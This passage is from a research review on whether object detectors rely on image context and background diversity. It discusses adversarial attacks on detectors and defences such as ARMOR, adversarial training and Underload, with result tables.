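Lau and colleagues also used integrated gradients on 1,000 pictures with another detector, EfficientDet-D4. This method estimates how much each pixel contributes to a score. For most categories, pixels inside the box contributed most of the score. The detector may still depend on context, because a small contribution from outside the box can determine whether an object with a borderline score reaches the threshold.

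*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to paint new backgrounds around real objects, either from a text description or by searching for a background that raises a classifier's loss. The adversarial backgrounds found by this search reduced the performance of image classifiers by about 69% on average. Detectors were also affected, but less so. Malik and colleagues link this to the way detectors take the relation between object and background into account. The backgrounds may also have harmed detectors less because they were chosen to target a classifier.

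### Context dependence and background diversity

Together, these experiments give good evidence that detectors depend on context. They provide much less evidence for or against the argument from diversity, which holds that varied background surrounds the objects in feature space. That argument concerns the range of examples a detector learned to reject, and pasting a dog into a new test scene doesn't change what the detector has learned.

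A detector could depend on context because its training pictures had too little variety. If every cow in training stood on grass, the detector may treat grass as part of the evidence for a cow and miss a cow on a beach. Training on cows in more varied surroundings should then reduce this dependence, whereas according to the argument from diversity, more varied background causes more background confusion.

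"Background" also has two meanings here. It can mean the scenery around an object, some of which falls inside the object's box and helps the detector recognise it. It can also mean the background class, which the detector learns from boxes that don't hold an object. The swaps change the scenery, while the argument from diversity is about the background class.

Detectors' reliance on context may help explain why ordinary attacks work. FGSM and PGD usually alter the whole picture, so they can weaken both an object's own features and the supporting evidence around it. Researchers could measure each contribution by running PGD with the same pixel budget on the object alone, on its surroundings alone and on both, then counting how many objects the detector mistakes for background in each case.

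### An experiment that varies diversity alone

Two of these studies also trained detectors on altered pictures. Zlotnikov and colleagues added pictures of objects on new backgrounds, and Saha and colleagues pasted objects into unrelated photographs. But neither study separated the effect of more varied background from the other changes in the training pictures. To do so, researchers could train three copies of a detector on the same object pictures and add the same number of photographs without objects to each copy's training set. The added photographs would show 5 kinds of scene for the first copy, 50 for the second and 365 for the third. Each copy would train on the same boxes from the object pictures and an equal number of background boxes from the added photographs, so the variety of the background class would differ but the number of boxes and the scenery around the objects would not.

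Five kinds of scene might by chance contain unusually many things that resemble the objects, so the researchers would need to repeat the training with different selections of scenes and measure how close the background features are to the object features in each copy of the detector.

The researchers would next set the thresholds so that all copies have equal recall on clean pictures, then run PGD at several budgets and record whether each previously found object keeps its label, gets a wrong one or loses its box. If diversity causes background confusion, the share of objects without a box should rise from the first copy to the third, even when the background is equally close to the objects in all three. If the share stays the same, diversity is not the cause, however strongly the detectors depend on context. Swapping backgrounds as in ContextShift would then show whether the added variety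 had also changed that dependence.

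## Experiments that change what the detector learns about background

No published study appears to have varied only the number of scenes in a detector's training images. But several have changed the training background for other reasons, and their results help show whether mistaking objects for background depends on what a detector has learned to reject.

### Training with the background blacked out

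Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained YOLOv3 to find cars in aerial images even when patches on the roofs were meant to hide the cars. "Car" was the only category, so a patch couldn't make the detector mislabel a car as another kind of object. They used 780 frames for training and 63 for testing, all from one camera above a side street.

ARMOR trains the detector in three phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on the street frames, the second uses frames with everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out, and the third mixes the blacked-out frames with the originals. Wang and colleagues also put patches of random pixels on the cars and simulated different weather during training.

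They tested two attacks. In the transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch from the detector as it was before any training on the street frames and knows nothing of the defence. In the defence-aware attack, the attacker computes the patch from the fine-tuned detector itself. The table gives the mean confidence on all real cars and the average precision (AP) as they added each part of the training:

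| Training | Confidence: no patch | Confidence: transfer | Confidence: defence-aware | AP: no patch | AP: transfer | AP: defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| With random patches and blacked-out phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
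| All three phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The blacked-out phase raised confidence on patched cars from 0.52 to 0.76 under the transfer attack and from 0.25 to 0.59 under the defence-aware attack. But it lowered average precision on unpatched cars from 1.00 to 0.64, because the detector reported many cars that weren't there. Wang and colleagues had expected this, since a detector trained on images where everything except the cars is black can learn that anything not black is a car. The mixed phase restored average precision to 1.00 and preserved most of the gain in confidence.

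The complete method, ARMOR, achieved much less when measured by average precision, which it raised only from 0.95 to 0.97. After ordinary fine-tuning, the detector already had an average precision of 0.95 on cars with the defence-aware patch, although its mean confidence for them was only 0.14. It must still have placed a box on nearly every patched car and scored those boxes above almost all the false ones. It would miss most of these cars at the usual confidence threshold of 0.50, but at a much lower threshold it could find most of them with few false boxes. On this street, the patch therefore hid cars mainly by pushing their scores below the threshold.

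The blacked-out phase lowered confidence on unpatched cars and raised it on patched cars, so the drop caused by the defence-aware patch shrank from 0.71 to 0.22. The detector also seems to depend less on a car's surroundings. With patches around the car instead of on it, ARMOR's confidence was 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for other defences. This change made the detector less confident when the cars themselves looked unfamiliar. On unpatched toy cars blurred by motion, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning.

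Blacking out the background changes several things at once, so these results don't show that less varied background reduces background confusion. YOLOv3 still trains on about as many background boxes, but most are now plain black and easy to reject, so the amount of background that has much effect on training falls along with its variety. The blackout also removes the road as evidence for a car, and the extra phase gives the detector more training. Wang and colleagues also didn't test blacked-out frames without random patches.

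Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to features that concentrate on the car. They estimated that the features vary in 1.64 independent directions for ARMOR and 1.74 for the original detector. This is weak evidence, since the standard deviations were above 0.5 and the original detector had not trained on the street frames.

### Adding pictures without the target

Wille, Fischer and Raine (2025), in *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?*, made the opposite change, without an attack. They trained two versions of YOLO11n, a small YOLO model, to find scallops in seafloor photographs, one only on pictures with scallops and the other also on pictures without any. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the additional pictures lowered recall from 74.2% to 24.0% and the share of reported boxes that were wrong from 75.6% to 35.8%. For every 100 scallops, correct detections fell from 74 to 24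 and wrong boxes from about 230 to about 13.

Both this study and the blacked-out phase of ARMOR suggest that a detector that learns from more background reports fewer false objects but misses more real ones. The class-imbalance explanation predicts this tradeoff. With ten times as much background per object in training, a perfect network's logits fall by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.09. Wille and colleagues compared the two versions at the same threshold, so such a shift could explain much of their result.

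The added pictures also made the background more varied. Many contained sea urchins, starfish or sea cucumbers, whose labels Wille and colleagues had removed, so the detector learned to treat these animals as background. The drop in recall could therefore come from the amount of background, its variety or the presence of particular lookalikes.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of the amount of background alone. They kept the pictures without the target species but reduced the number of labelled animals to match the number of scallops. For sea urchins, recall fell from 88.0% to 51.8%, and the share of wrong boxes fell from 14.2% to 4.0%. Starfish and sea cucumbers showed the same pattern. Having fewer examples could explain the lower recall, but we would not normally expect it to reduce false positives too. A higher ratio of background to objects explains both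 changes.

SSD's recall also fell for all three species, but the share of wrong boxes rose from 13.4% to 21.1% for starfish and from 21.9% to 66.1% for sea cucumbers. SSD's usual training rule may explain why it behaved differently. The rule selects up to three background boxes for each object box in a picture, so a picture without objects might contribute little or nothing. If so, the balance of errors depends on how much background the training rule uses rather than how much the dataset contains.

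More background doesn't always lower recall, even for YOLO models. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) reports tests of YOLOv8n and YOLOv11m on river pictures, with 0% to 40% of the training pictures containing no objects. Both detectors had their highest recall at 20%. Compared with training without such pictures, YOLOv11m missed less human litter (23% instead of 30%) but more natural debris (52% instead of 37%). Natural debris may look more like the added background than litter does, which would fit the idea that lookalikes matter more than variety.

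*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the kind of background from that of the number of pictures. Adding pictures with replaced backgrounds lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv8n from 0.691 to 0.560, while adding pictures of isolated objects made no clear difference. The two training sets had 183 and 186 pictures, so their size can't explain the gap. But replaced backgrounds can look unnatural as well as varied, and mean average precision doesn't show whether the detector missed more waste or reported more false objects.

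### Whether adversarial training restores objects or corrects names

Adversarial training trains a detector on attacked pictures instead of changing the scenery. An early version for detectors, *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed the imbalance between object categories. An ordinary attack on a picture of ten chairs and one dog mostly raises the loss on the chairs. The class-aware attack averages the loss within each category first, so the dog counts as much as all the chairs together. With SSD on COCO, training on these attacks raised mean average precision from 0.030 to 0.142 under a PGD attack on the classification loss, but lowered it from 0.451 to 0.237 on clean pictures. The averages include only boxes matched to objects, so the method does not address the imbalance between objects and background.

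Winter and colleagues provide better evidence on missed objects because they measured localisation and classification separately. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models on VOC images that were either unaltered or altered by one or more attacks. In the mixed sets, each original image appeared only once, so mixing attacks did not make the training set larger.

The table gives two percentages for YOLOv3: APloc, which ignores names, followed by CSR, the share of objects whose most confident well-placed box has the right name. The numbers after EBAD, the renaming attack, are its pixel budgets in brightness levels:

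| Fine-tuning pictures | Clean | EBAD, 10 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 / 85.8 | 64.7 / 42.1 | 64.0 / 41.7 | 5.2 / 25.6 |
| Ordinary | 80.0 / 83.8 | 65.6 / 60.9 | 62.9 / 46.2 | 5.2 / 22.3 |
| EBAD, 50 | 74.5 / 79.9 | 75.1 / 78.5 | 72.8 / 73.9 | 57.5 / 66.4 |
| OSFD | 77.7 / 82.2 | 77.3 / 80.5 | 66.6 / 62.7 | 73.8 / 78.1 |
| Half OSFD, half EBAD, 50 | 76.7 / 81.5 | 77.2 / 80.6 | 72.5 / 73.7 | 72.6 / 77.3 |

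Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures more than doubled YOLOv3's mean average precision under the weaker EBAD attack, from 22.0 to 48.7. Most of this gain seems to come from naming objects correctly, because CSR rose by 18.8 points and APloc by only 0.9. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to training on pictures more like the test pictures. VOC also has only 20 categories, so the fine-tuned detector may have learned to avoid COCO's other 60 names. The gain was much smaller under the stronger EBAD attack, and it was also small for Faster R-CNN, whose CSR under the weaker attack rose only from 51.6 to 54.2.

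Ordinary fine-tuning did not improve localisation under OSFD, the attack that isn't designed to cause a particular kind of error. Training on OSFD images raised APloc from 5.2 to 73.8. This gain can't come from corrected class labels, but it could come from detecting objects that were previously missed, producing fewer false or duplicate boxes, or both.

Every object that CSR counts has a well-placed box, so CSR sets an upper limit on the number of missed objects. Under OSFD, at most 74 of every 100 objects could have lacked a well-placed box before OSFD training, and at most 22 could have lacked one afterward. Background confusion is therefore limited after adversarial training, but these upper limits don't show how many vanished objects the training restored. Counting the objects without a well-placed box before and after training would show this.

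Training on one attack also helped against others. EBAD mainly changes the class names given to objects, yet training on its strongest version raised APloc under OSFD from 5.2 to 57.5. This suggests that the training makes features harder to disturb in general and doesn't only move the boundary between objects and background. OSFD training protected less completely against EBAD. Under the strongest EBAD attack, it raised CSR from 41.7 to 62.7 but APloc only from 64.0 to 66.6. Training on an equal mix of the two attacks protected against each almost as well as training on that attack alone.

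Winter and colleagues also tried training on a mix of attacked and clean pictures. When only a quarter of the training pictures came from the CAA attack, YOLOv3's mean average precision under OSFD was 23.0, compared with 53.0 when all the pictures were attacked. Its score on clean pictures was about 2 points higher with the mixed set.

These gains may be smaller against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Winter and colleagues appear to have tested the fine-tuned detectors on perturbations computed from the original weights, as in the transfer attack on ARMOR. After OSFD training, YOLOv3 had a slightly higher mean average precision under a weak CAA attack (73.9) than on clean images (73.5), which would be surprising if the attack had targeted the new weights.

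### Training against invented objects

After YOLOv3 was trained on pictures attacked with PhantomSponges, which adds false objects, its CSR on clean pictures was 83.3, almost the same as the 83.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its CSR under the PhantomSponges attack was 81.2, compared with 72.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. These results don't support the idea that training a detector to invent fewer objects always makes it miss more real ones. But the detector may have learned to ignore the attack's fixed pattern without becoming more cautious elsewhere.

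*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents Underload, a defence against attacks that vary from picture to picture. These attacks slow the detector down by filling a picture with false objects. This works because, once there are enough boxes, the time needed to remove duplicates grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. Underload attacks the objectness loss during training but uses a mask to keep the perturbation off most of each object, so the detector learns mainly from attacked background.

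The table compares it with Choi and Tian's defence, which also trains on objectness attacks but perturbs the whole picture. It gives the mean average precision of YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, on VOC:

| Training | Clean | PhantomSponges | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Objectness attack, whole picture | 55.9 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
| Objectness attack, mostly background (Underload) | 68.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 |

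Underload gave better protection and lost 4.4 points on clean pictures, compared with 17.4 for the other method. When Wang and colleagues varied the size of the mask, accuracy on clean pictures rose as the mask covered more of each object and its surroundings. Accuracy under attack peaked when the mask was about 90% of the object's size. Much of the clean-picture accuracy lost in this kind of adversarial training may therefore come from perturbing objects rather than from learning to reject background more firmly.

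Mean average precision on clean pictures fell much more on BDD, a collection of driving scenes with many small vehicles and pedestrians, where YOLOv5s dropped from 50.7 to 34.6. A detector that learns to reject suspicious background might well start missing small objects, but Wang and colleagues report only mean average precision, which doesn't separate missed objects from other errors. They also didn't test Underload against attacks that hide objects.

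They concentrated on background because false objects are easier to create there than on top of existing objects. They didn't measure how much perturbation it takes to hide an object, so this doesn't show that inventing one is easier than hiding one. They also found that the kind of background affects which false objects appear. The same attack created more false cars than boats on a racing track, more boats than cars on a beach, and about as many of each on an entirely black picture. Some backgrounds therefore seem to be closer to particular categories, so what a detector learns from additional background probably depends on which categories that background resembles.
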